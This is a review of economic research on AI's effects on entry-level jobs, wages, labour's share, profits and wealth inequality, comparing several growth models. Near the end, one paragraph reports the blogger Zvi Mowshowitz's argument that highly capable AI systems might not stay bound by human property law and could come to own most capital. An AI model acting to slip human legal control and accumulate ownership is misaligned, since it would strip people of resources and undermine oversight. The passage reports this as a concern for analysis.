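The main dispute is whether AI caused the decline in entry-level jobs. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. The US central bank started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and eventually raised them by more than 5 percentage points. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) that new workers suffer first when companies stop hiring and fewer people quit.

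Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, also tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for rate sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US government records and a different method and concluded that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

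Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) finds that exposed jobs were already declining before the chatbot appeared. In the ADP data, early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 came later and took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so a correction of over-hiring cannot easily explain them. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations makes little difference.

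Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. The estimated gap halves when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. If schooling suffered during the pandemic and employers became warier of recent graduates, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, and then the adjustment would remove part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

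Exposure measures capture what AI could help with, which may differ from what people use it for. Five other measures gave similar results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly used it as an aid. The displacement effect explains this pattern better than a general slowdown in hiring does, though Claude's users may not be typical of people who use AI.

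The size of the gap depends heavily on the data:

| Source | Period | Young workers' employment in the most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, no adjustment | November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 points lower than in the least exposed |
| ADP, adjusted for education | November 2022 to June 2026 | 9 points lower |
| ADP, no adjustment | 2022 to 2024 | 13 points lower |
| American Community Survey | 2022 to 2024 | 2 points lower, not statistically significant |
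| Tucker's government records | Ten quarters after ChatGPT's release | Fell by 12%, stable in less exposed industries |

The American Community Survey, a large national survey, closely matches ADP's data on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health care and public administration, where it shows exposed young workers doing better than others. Recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. ADP's sample also contains mostly larger companies, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms outside the sample.

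Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used another national survey and again found an employment decline only among young workers. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, the decline came mainly from fewer people entering work for the first time or after a break, and it only slightly affected total unemployment.

The timing still doesn't fit the AI explanation well. Tucker found that hiring of young people fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, calls the early timing "somewhat surprising" because the models of 2022 could do so little.

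Danish data allow a more direct test because Humlum and Vestergaard know which employers encouraged chatbot use. Employment of young workers also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. They calculate that the workplaces encouraging it could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. The comparison would miss cuts by employers that expected AI to replace beginners but had not yet adopted it. The data also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

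AI has probably contributed to the recent decline in entry-level jobs exposed to it, since the gap has outlasted the rise in interest rates and varies with how people use AI. AI is a weaker explanation for the decline in 2022 and 2023.

### Freelancers and call centres

Clients can stop buying from a freelancer without dismissing anyone, so lost demand quickly reduces freelancers' income. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Marciniak reports that a strong record did not protect them, and that some of the best freelancers lost more than others. Clients gained because they could produce the text or picture themselves or pay less for it.

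Unlike the freelancers' income, the Danish employees' pay did not change. Employees have contracts and can move to other tasks when a chatbot saves them time, while a freelancer who sells only translations or illustrations has to find new customers. The difference suggests that employment can delay a loss of income, but the freelance results do not show how large the loss would be for employees. Online freelancers also sell unusually well-defined tasks, which clients can easily give to AI.

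The number of customer problems limits how much work call centres have. If cheaper support does not lead customers to call more often, a 15% rise in problems resolved per hour means a company needs fewer agents. Young people's employment in customer support has fallen in both the United States and Denmark. In Denmark, however, support workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut jobs noticeably more than others, so even in customer support, the evidence does not establish that faster work leads to job losses.

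### Measuring the effect on labour's share

Suppose AI raises a support centre's output per hour by 15% and pay does not change. If prices also stay the same, labour's share of the centre's sales falls from, say, 60% to 52%. If competition instead forces the centre to cut prices by 13%, the share stays at 60% and customers receive the gain.

Data on pay alone therefore cannot show what has happened to labour's share. Humlum and Vestergaard have Danish companies' accounts only up to 2022, before the technology spread, and ADP's records contain no sales or profits. Measuring the change would require data on value added, wages and spending on AI services for the same firms before and after they adopted AI. Spending on AI services matters because a firm that pays an AI supplier passes part of the gain on to it. If the supplier pays out little of its income in wages, labour's share could fall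 across the economy even if it holds steady at the firm.

Some evidence suggests that AI favours firms that are already large. According to Marciniak, Tania Babina and colleagues found that US companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment. They also found that larger companies gained most and that industries became more concentrated. A shift towards larger companies could lower labour's share, as in the superstar explanation. However, the research mostly concerns AI from before ChatGPT, and faster-growing companies may have invested more in AI because they had more money.

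AI probably had little effect on the national labour share before 2026. Barr (2026) reports in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that only 17% of US businesses, and about 30% of those with more than 250 employees, said they used AI in a December 2025 Census Bureau survey. The labour share's record low in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI has taken income from workers, although investment in data centres may have contributed to that low.

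### What older tools reveal about newer agents

The size of the early gains is weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. The writing and customer-support studies tested assistants that suggested text to a person. The Danish records end before agents that complete whole programming tasks came into wide use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, up from almost none two years earlier.

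The GitHub study is the best guide to how results change as tools improve, because it applies the same method to each generation of tools. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, while all three generations together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Better tools led to more finished software, but the gain in releases shrank from about a quarter of the gain in commits to a sixth. Human work still limited output even when agents could write most of the code.

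That limit could weaken quickly if AI also takes over the checking. Automated reviews overtook human ones within months at He and colleagues' company, though people still approved changes. The elasticity of 0.25 applies when someone has to review the code, so it cannot predict output or pay when nobody reviews it.

The Danish finding on pay may hold for longer than the productivity estimates, because it depends partly on how employers reward individual workers, which changes more slowly than software. An employer that does not pay a worker more for saving an hour a day has little obvious reason to pay more when an agent saves that worker three hours, unless competitors try to hire the worker. Whether competitors would try depends on how much of the job still needs a person, and these data come from workplaces where most of the job still did.

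## Economic models of wages when AI can do most work

Economic models give very different predictions for wages if AI did most of the work that people do today. In some, wages grow forever, and in others they fall by almost two thirds within a few years. The predictions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how fast capital can grow and whether some tasks remain that only people can do.

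### Why plentiful capital would raise average pay

The most optimistic result comes from *Robot Arithmetic*, a paper by Caselli and Manning. Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, a talk from 2018, derives it from three assumptions. Markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and firms can get as much capital as they want at a fixed cost. Workers then receive whatever is left after firms have paid for capital:

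total wages = output − (cost of a unit of capital × units of capital)

Suppose an economy produces $100, spends $40 on machines and pays $60 in wages. A new technology lets it produce $160 with machines that cost $95, which leaves $65 for workers. Pay rises even though labour's share of output falls from 60% to 41%.

Pay cannot fall to $55 in this economy. If it did, a firm could go back to the old machines, hire workers for slightly more than $55 and keep almost $5 as profit. Other firms would do the same and bid pay back up to at least $60. This holds whether the technology replaces workers or helps them.

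It fails if the old machines come to cost more than $40. If investors demand a higher return, or machines become more expensive relative to consumer goods, they might cost $50, and the old method would leave only $50 for wages. Manning points out that workers would then be suffering from too little investment rather than too much. Workers can also lose if firms raise their markups, or if production depends on something else in fixed supply, such as land, whose owners then collect the gain.

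Caselli and Manning compare economies in which the capital stock has fully adjusted, so their result does not show how long workers would wait for gains. It also concerns the average wage, and although at least one type of worker must gain, that group could be small. All types gain only if people can move freely between occupations in the long run. Manning offers some evidence that they can. American occupations whose employment grew 10% faster between 1980 and 2012 had pay that grew at most 0.5% faster. This ease of movement may be more typical of young people choosing an occupation than of older people losing one, as the experience of telephone operators suggests.

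### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine what happens when machines can do nearly everything. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do every task that people can. They divide work into elementary tasks and rank these by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

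New occupations offer workers little protection in this model. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job, such as writing prompts for AI, only recombines elementary tasks that people already did, like reading a text and judging it. If machines can do all the elementary tasks, they can do the new jobs too, so the reinstatement effect eventually stops.

Wages depend on whether labour is scarcer than capital, relative to the tasks each can do. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 1,000 units of capital and 100 units of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those gets 12.5 units of capital, while each of the other 20 gets only 5 units of labour, so labour earns more than capital. If machines can do 91 tasks, every task gets about 11 units. Beyond that point, some workers compete with machines, and an hour of work earns only what a machine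 earns for doing the same work. In one of the paper's examples, wages fall by about 85% as the share of tasks that are automated rises from 83% to 91%.

More capital postpones this fall. The table applies the paper's formulas and parameters, with pay and capital measured relative to their starting levels:

| Tasks machines can do | Pay if capital stays fixed | Pay if capital grows enough to keep its return unchanged | Capital this requires |
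|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 99% | 0.36 | about 690 | about 1,700 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 | No amount is enough |

The third column is Caselli and Manning's optimistic case, in which pay rises enormously because a vast amount of production depends on the few remaining human tasks. Their condition fails in the last row, where machines can do everything. Extra machines then no longer make people scarcer, and the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6% a year to 40%, however many machines investors build.

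If some human tasks always remain, the result depends on the speed of automation. With the paper's parameters, wages grow by 2% a year if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Faster automation raises wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9% a year. Above that rate, capital cannot grow fast enough to keep up with automation. At an automation rate of 12%, wages grow by 12% a year but output grows by 18%, so labour's share of output tends to zero. The 2024 text gives the limit as 100%, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates. Above an automation rate of 18%, wages collapse. The paper's revised abstract likewise gives sufficiently slow automation as the condition for wages to rise forever.

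Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. They end about 64% below their starting level and stay there while output grows by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** The same collapse comes after about three years.
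- **A burst of automation.** AI quickly takes over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

Other assumptions can change these paths. If 10% of income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the limited supply restricts how much capital is worth building. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start growing again after a collapse, since better technology makes human work more productive too. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce even if machines could do them.

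### Pay and the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all work in principle but that computing is costly. He distinguishes bottleneck tasks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary tasks, which can stay fixed. Energy production, logistics and science are likely bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

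As computing power grows, AI takes over every bottleneck task, because relying on a fixed number of people for those tasks would limit economic growth. People may keep some supplementary tasks because computing is worth more elsewhere. In both kinds of work, however, no employer will pay a person more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

Suppose that 10^15 operations per second of computing power rents for $3 an hour, a price chosen for easy arithmetic. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. If AI needs 10^16 to do a job, it costs $30 an hour, so a worker can earn no more than that for the same job. If it needs 10^18, the ceiling is $3,000 an hour.

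An economy with 100 workers at the $30 ceiling has the equivalent of 1,000 units of computing in its workforce. When AI does some of every kind of work, each unit adds $3 of output an hour, whether it comes from a person or a machine:

| Units of machine computing | Output per hour | Hourly pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $30 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $30,000 | $30 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $300,000 | $30 | 1% |

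As computing accumulates, labour's share of income tends to zero, although nobody's pay falls. A worker can earn no more than it would cost to have computers do the same job. If the job takes ten units of computing and each unit rents for $3, the ceiling on pay is $30. The rent stays at $3 as computing accumulates, because firms can always use another unit to produce $3 more. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower pay either. If they halve the computing needed for every job, each unit produces twice as much and rents for $6, so the ceiling stays at $30. But if they halve it only in one small occupation, the rent stays at $3 and that occupation's ceiling drops to $15.

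The timing is very uncertain. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second. Eight billion brains could perform 80,000 to 8 million times as many. If computing power grew as fast as it did between 1980 and 2007, when it rose a thousandfold, computers would take 44 to 62 years to match those brains. If it doubled every six months, as the computing used to train leading AI models has done, they would take 8 to 12 years.

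Comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best, does not prevent this outcome. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country usually goes on producing both goods, and its costs set the prices. AI would be in the position of the large country. People would still gain from working, but what they could charge would depend on AI's costs.

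Restrepo also proves that if people and computing are the only scarce resources, total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old pay. If land and energy were also scarce, the zone would have to compete with AI firms for them.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof's pre-AGI economy has no computing or other machines. Today's workers already earn more because they work with machines. Korinek and Suh's model gives a similar result, with pay (in the model's units) of 0.5 without machines, 1.4 at the start of the simulations and 0.5 again after full automation. The two models therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since the first compares pay after AGI with pay in an economy without machines, and Korinek and Suh's compares it with pay in an economy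 like today's.

Wages also depend on the path to full automation. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, total wages rise throughout, and wages within each occupation fall only temporarily. If computing is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can cut pay suddenly. Workers lose most when AI learns the last task they could do, because they have no other work to move to.

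### When scarce human tasks hold back the economy

In other models, the remaining human tasks keep much of their value for a long time. If tasks complement one another, spending shifts to the human ones as automation makes the others cheap. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that bottlenecks could limit growth even as automation spreads, although growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

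Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such bottlenecks weak links and use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. As supporting evidence they point to computers, whose share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If AI could do a set of tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise by the factor

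(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the tasks' current share of income and σ is the elasticity. Unlimited software, about 2% of the economy, would raise output by about 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of income, would raise it by just under a fifth.

A simplified version of the second case shows what might happen to pay. Cognitive workers, other workers and owners of capital each start with a third of income, and the two groups of workers are equally large. AI then makes cognitive work unlimited and free:

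| What happens next | Output | Average pay across all workers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers find no other job | +19% | −11% | 50% |
| They move into the remaining human work | +48% | −63% | 17% |
| They move, and capital grows 2.7-fold | +169% | +169% | 67% |

In the first row, the other workers' pay rises by 78% because their work is now the bottleneck, while the cognitive workers earn nothing. In the second, the cognitive workers move into those jobs, which makes that work less scarce, and capital becomes the bottleneck. In the third, capital grows until its return is back at the original level, and everyone who works gains. The example optimistically assumes that cognitive workers can do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. It still shows that a bottleneck task raises pay only while the people who can do it are scarce and the capital they work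 with is plentiful.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run. If people always keep 3% of tasks, labour's share eventually approaches 100%, but growth slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share reaches 100%. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Capital's share then settles near 36%, so pay grows about as fast as output.

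If machines keep improving at their historical pace across the economy, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

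These simulations rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period. By those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in American business since 1950. If tasks were actually automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum falls to 0.1 points. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports a figure of 5% from a presentation only six weeks before the March version of the paper.

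Daron Acemoglu made a much more modest forecast in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated 0.7 points a year.

The decade is not over, and national productivity figures also reflect older automation and other factors, so we cannot yet use them to tell which number is closer. But the forecast is now a poor guide to what AI can do, because it predates the agents that took over most of the coding at the company He and colleagues studied. It was based on AI's early uses, so it is of little help in predicting an economy in which AI does most work.

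### The models compared

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Supply of capital | Tasks left to people | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Any | Unlimited at a fixed cost | Any number | Average rises | Can fall |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 0.5 | Grows with saving | Shrinking, never zero | Rises about 2% a year | Falls slightly |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | 0.5 | Grows with saving | None after 5 or 20 years | Falls by about 64% | Tends to zero |
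| Korinek and Suh, scarce minerals | 0.5 | Limited by the minerals | Shrinking, never zero | Peaks after about ten years, then falls | Falls |
| Restrepo | Any | Computing grows without limit | Some supplementary ones | Cannot exceed the cost of computing | Tends to zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, permanent weak links | 0.3 | 20% of output invested | 3% forever | Growth slows to about 0.5% a year | Tends to 100% |
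| Jones and Tonetti, intermediate case | 0.3 | 20% of output invested | Shrinking, never zero | Rises with output | About 64% |

### Which assumptions past evidence can inform

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1, which suggests that the two complement each other. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts it at about 0.3, while Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and, much less precisely, 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI lowers wages only if the elasticity is far above standard estimates.

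Those estimates are mostly based on machines that needed people to run them, so they may not apply to AI that can do a whole job alone. The elasticity also stops mattering near full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the point at which labour stops being scarce depends only on capital per worker, and Restrepo's pay ceiling holds for any elasticity.

The historical evidence on the supply of capital is less reassuring. Allen attributes Britain's long wage stagnation to a shortage of capital. The safe speeds of automation in Korinek and Suh's model assume that the economy eventually invests 56% of its output. If it invested 20%, the share Jones and Tonetti use, then once machines did almost everything, investment would do little more than replace those that wore out. No constant speed of automation would then be slow enough to keep wages growing forever.

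Jones and Tonetti's estimates imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year between 1950 and 2023, much slower than the pace at which automation hurts wages in Korinek and Suh's model. Nobody has observed how wages respond when machines take over 10% or 20% of the remaining tasks in a year.

Labour's eventual share of income depends most on whether any bottleneck tasks will remain for people, which past evidence cannot show. At the historical pace of improvement, Jones and Tonetti's three scenarios look the same for about 75 years. Labour's share then goes to zero in one, to 100% in another and to neither in the third. Wages are also a poor warning sign, because in Korinek and Suh's simulation where AGI arrives after 20 years, they still rise in the early years, as they would if people were going to keep the most valuable tasks.

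## Profits, prices and ownership if AI does most work

When AI replaces workers, the savings on wages can go to customers as lower prices or to the owners of AI companies, chips and other assets. Michael Barr of the US central bank described both outcomes at Yale University in November 2026. If AI companies keep competing, he said, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses grow, Reuters reported. If a few companies win, most of the gains could go to their owners while labour's share of income keeps falling. Barr did not predict either outcome. He said the result would also depend on workers' bargaining power and on whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

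### Competition and the savings from AI

Suppose a bookkeeping firm charges $100 for a job that costs it $60 in wages and $40 in other expenses, including a normal return for its owners. AI then does the same work with computing that costs $5 to provide. Who receives the $55 saving depends on where competition is weak:

| Where competition is weak | Price of the AI | Price of the bookkeeping | Who receives most of the saving |
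|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $5 | $45 | Customers |
| Among bookkeeping firms | $5 | $100 | Owners of bookkeeping firms |
| Among AI developers | Almost $60 | Almost $100 | Owners of AI developers |
| Among chipmakers | Almost $60 | Almost $100 | Owners of chipmakers |

The bookkeepers lose the same $60 in every row.

In the past, most of the value of new technology went to customers, because rivals copied innovations and prices fell. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give the example of railways, which did more for the people who bought and sold the goods they carried than for the railways' owners.

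Nordhaus's figure is an average over many innovations, most of which had far less reach than AI. If AI added $10 trillion a year to output, 2.2% of that would still be $220 billion. An AI developer could also keep a larger percentage if rivals could not copy its models.

So far, rivals have caught up quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that 16 developers had overtaken OpenAI's original GPT-4 within about 20 months of its release. People comparing answers from the top-ranked and fourth-ranked models would be expected to prefer the top model only 58% of the time. Over the same period, the cost of a given amount of OpenAI's output fell by 92%. Korinek and Vipra describe the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of producing one more unit.

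Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers can charge. By the scores Korinek and Vipra report, people in November 2024 would have preferred the top-ranked model to Meta's free Llama 3.1 only about 60% of the time. As long as free models stay this close, a developer can charge a high price for its newest abilities only briefly, unless customers find it hard to switch. The scores leave out models that companies keep for their own use. A developer with a much better private model could profit by selling what the model makes, such as drugs or software, rather than access to it.

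### Why AI could still become concentrated

A model costs a lot to train but little to run for one more customer. Suppose developing a model costs $1 billion a year and each job uses $1 of computing. If four developers each sell 250 million jobs a year, they have to charge $5 per job to break even. A single developer that sold all one billion jobs would break even at $2. If competition pushes the price down to $1, each developer loses $1 billion a year. Some will eventually leave the market or merge, and those that remain can then raise prices.

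Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for leading models, a fixed cost, roughly tripled every year for 15 years. One model can also serve many industries, which gives large developers an advantage. But the high cost doesn't keep out every new company. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

AI may also help its developers build better AI. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) said this could give the leading companies an unprecedented advantage. But in November he said competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, IANS reported.

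Profits may go to chipmakers even if developers compete fiercely. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that one company, Nvidia, had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Even customers who use a free model have to pay for the chips to run it. High chip profits attract investment in new factories and designs, which could bring prices down, but chip factories are expensive and rely on highly specialised equipment.

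Large technology companies have also invested in many AI developers, and some of them supply those developers with computing power. Korinek and Vipra worry that a company active at several stages of AI production could favour its own products or deny rivals what they need. Because of this risk, the low prices of 2024, though good evidence of competition then, are a weak guide to how competitive the market would be if AI did most work.

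### What cheap AI does for household budgets

Users of generative AI seem to get far more value from it than they pay for. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. For about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, compared with the main developers' American revenue of about $7 billion in 2024.

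People may misjudge what a service is worth to them, and the estimate predates AI agents that can do long tasks. If developers charged too little to recover their training costs, investors paid for part of the benefit to users, and that benefit could shrink when investors want their money back.

Cheaper digital services help households less if housing costs rise. Suppose a household spends $4,000 a month, including $1,400 on rent and $200 on digital services. If the digital services became free, the household would save $200, but a 15% rise in rent would cost it $210.

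Competition lowers the price of software because companies can copy it almost without limit, but nobody can make more land in a popular city. If AI makes some people richer and they spend part of the money on living there, they bid up rents for everyone. Robots might make construction cheaper, but that would not lower the price of the land, and could raise it if builders competed for sites.

Trammell and Patel suggest that city land could instead become cheaper, because much of its value comes from being near other people, including employers, and this may matter less when few people work. They point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But people also live in cities for family, friends and entertainment, so cities would not necessarily become affordable if people stopped commuting.

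### Who owns the assets

Wealth in the United States is much more concentrated than income. In his July speech, Barr cited the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, in which the richest tenth of households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%. In November, he cited the Fed's Survey of Consumer Finances, which puts the top tenth's share at nearly three quarters and the bottom half's at about 2%. The accounts probably show less concentration partly because they include the value of traditional pensions, which the survey mostly omits.

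Company shares are more concentrated still. Trammell and Patel give this distribution of American households' public shares for 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Percentage of shares |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

If companies paid these shareholders an extra $1 trillion in dividends, the average household in the bottom half would receive about $150 and the average household in the richest 1% about $415,000, assuming 130 million households.

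Pension wealth is spread more widely than directly held shares, but it would not give everyone a stake in AI. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares, even through a retirement account. Many traditional pensions also promise a fixed income, so higher profits benefit the pensioner less than the employer or government that guarantees the pension.

Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, warns against treating owners of capital as a single class. About half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, usually equity in their own home. An ordinary house does not become more productive when AI improves. The largest gains may go to young AI companies while they are still private, when most people cannot invest in them. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

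### How automation raises the return on wealth

Automation can make wealth more unequal even if everyone has access to the same investments, as Benjamin Moll, Łukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo explain in *Uneven Growth* (2022). As in the task model, automation raises firms' demand for capital. Savers provide more only if they earn a higher return, which makes existing fortunes grow faster. Over 40 years, a fortune grows to about three times its size at 3% a year and seven times at 5%. People who live on wages gain little, because firms spend part of the savings from automation on the higher cost of capital.

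Caselli and Manning rule out this case in their optimistic result by assuming that firms can get unlimited capital at a fixed cost. In the model of Moll and colleagues, inequality rises and then levels off because some families lose or spend their fortunes. The size of the effect depends on how much the return has to rise before people save more, which is hard to measure.

Krugman argues that AI investment is already taking capital from the rest of the economy, especially housing construction and manufacturing. A data centre employs very few people for what it costs, so moving investment from factories to data centres lowers demand for labour. He therefore expects slower wage growth, though probably not mass unemployment. The effect would be smaller if AI companies raised more of their money from people who would otherwise have spent it on consumption.

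### Would inequality keep growing?

Trammell and Patel make the stronger claim that without heavy redistribution, almost everything could eventually belong to the heirs of those who are richest when AI takes over most work. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

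"Capital in the 22nd Century" argues that Piketty was wrong to say that inequality tended to grow in the past as the rich accumulated capital. Capital needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, its return fell and wages rose. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to a worker with two hands. If robots can do the work, more capital produces more income without workers, so this effect no longer limits capital's return or raises wages. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%.

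Wages can greatly slow the growth of wealth inequality, and full automation would take them away. Suppose one family has $10 million, another has $100,000, and both earn 10% a year on their wealth. If the rich family reinvests 80% of its returns and the other reinvests 40%, the rich family goes from being 100 times as wealthy to 660 times as wealthy after 50 years. If the poorer family also saves $10,000 a year from wages, the ratio after 50 years is only about 210.

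Trammell and Patel also expect rich investors to earn higher returns than other people, because they can pay for better advice and buy into private companies. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but this would happen less once AI starts and runs companies. AI could help small savers pool their money and earn returns nearly as high as those of large investors, though Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap completely.

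In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would approach 100%. For capital to grow without limit, each new machine must always earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a new machine has to earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Capital stops growing if a shortage of land, energy or anything else pushes the return below that level.

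In some models, capital earns far more than most savers require. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, it earns 40% a year after depreciation, and it would still earn 20% if faster obsolescence took away another 20 percentage points. But the return stays high only because nothing except capital and labour limits production in those simulations, an assumption Albrecht doubts.

Albrecht's objection is more about how far the process would go than whether it would start. If capital's share stopped rising at 75% of income, people who own no capital would still have to live on wages from the remaining quarter or on transfers.

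Trammell himself later questioned the premise of full automation in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which notes that people want some things, such as a concert, partly because other people provide them. If people spend a growing part of their income on such things as they get richer, labour could keep a substantial share of total income even after robots can do everything. Nobody knows how large this demand would be. Many people already choose recorded music over live performances most of the time because it is much cheaper.

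In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a different assumption, that people will keep owning the capital. If AI systems could own property, they would probably invest better than people and end up with most of it. If they could not own property but were far more capable than their owners, it is unclear why human property law would still bind them. If he is right, shares are a much less secure source of income than Trammell and Patel assume, for the rich as well as everyone else.

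Mowshowitz also asks whether inequality would matter if the poorest people lived far better than today's rich. In a sufficiently wealthy economy, a very small tax could pay for that standard of living. He thinks the political power that comes with great wealth is a better reason for concern, and the wealthy could also use that power to block the tax.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital in every country. Albrecht replies that such a tax would lead people to save less, leave workers with fewer machines and so lower their wages for as long as wages still matter. Workers could still be better off if the government gave them the revenue. For example, a worker who loses $5,000 in wages and receives $8,000 in transfers gains $3,000, even though the tax has made the economy smaller.

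### Countries that use AI but own little of it

Profits from AI go to the countries where its owners live, which may not be where people use it. Suppose a bank in a poor country pays local call-centre workers $100, then replaces them with a foreign AI service for $40. The bank or its customers save $60, but the workers lose $100. The country gains overall only if the workers can produce more than $40 worth of something else. If competition cuts the AI's price to $10, anything above $10 is enough. Competition among AI developers therefore matters even more to countries whose residents own no share of them.

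The outcome is worse if the call centre served a foreign bank. The country then loses $100 of export income, and the saving goes to the bank or its customers abroad.

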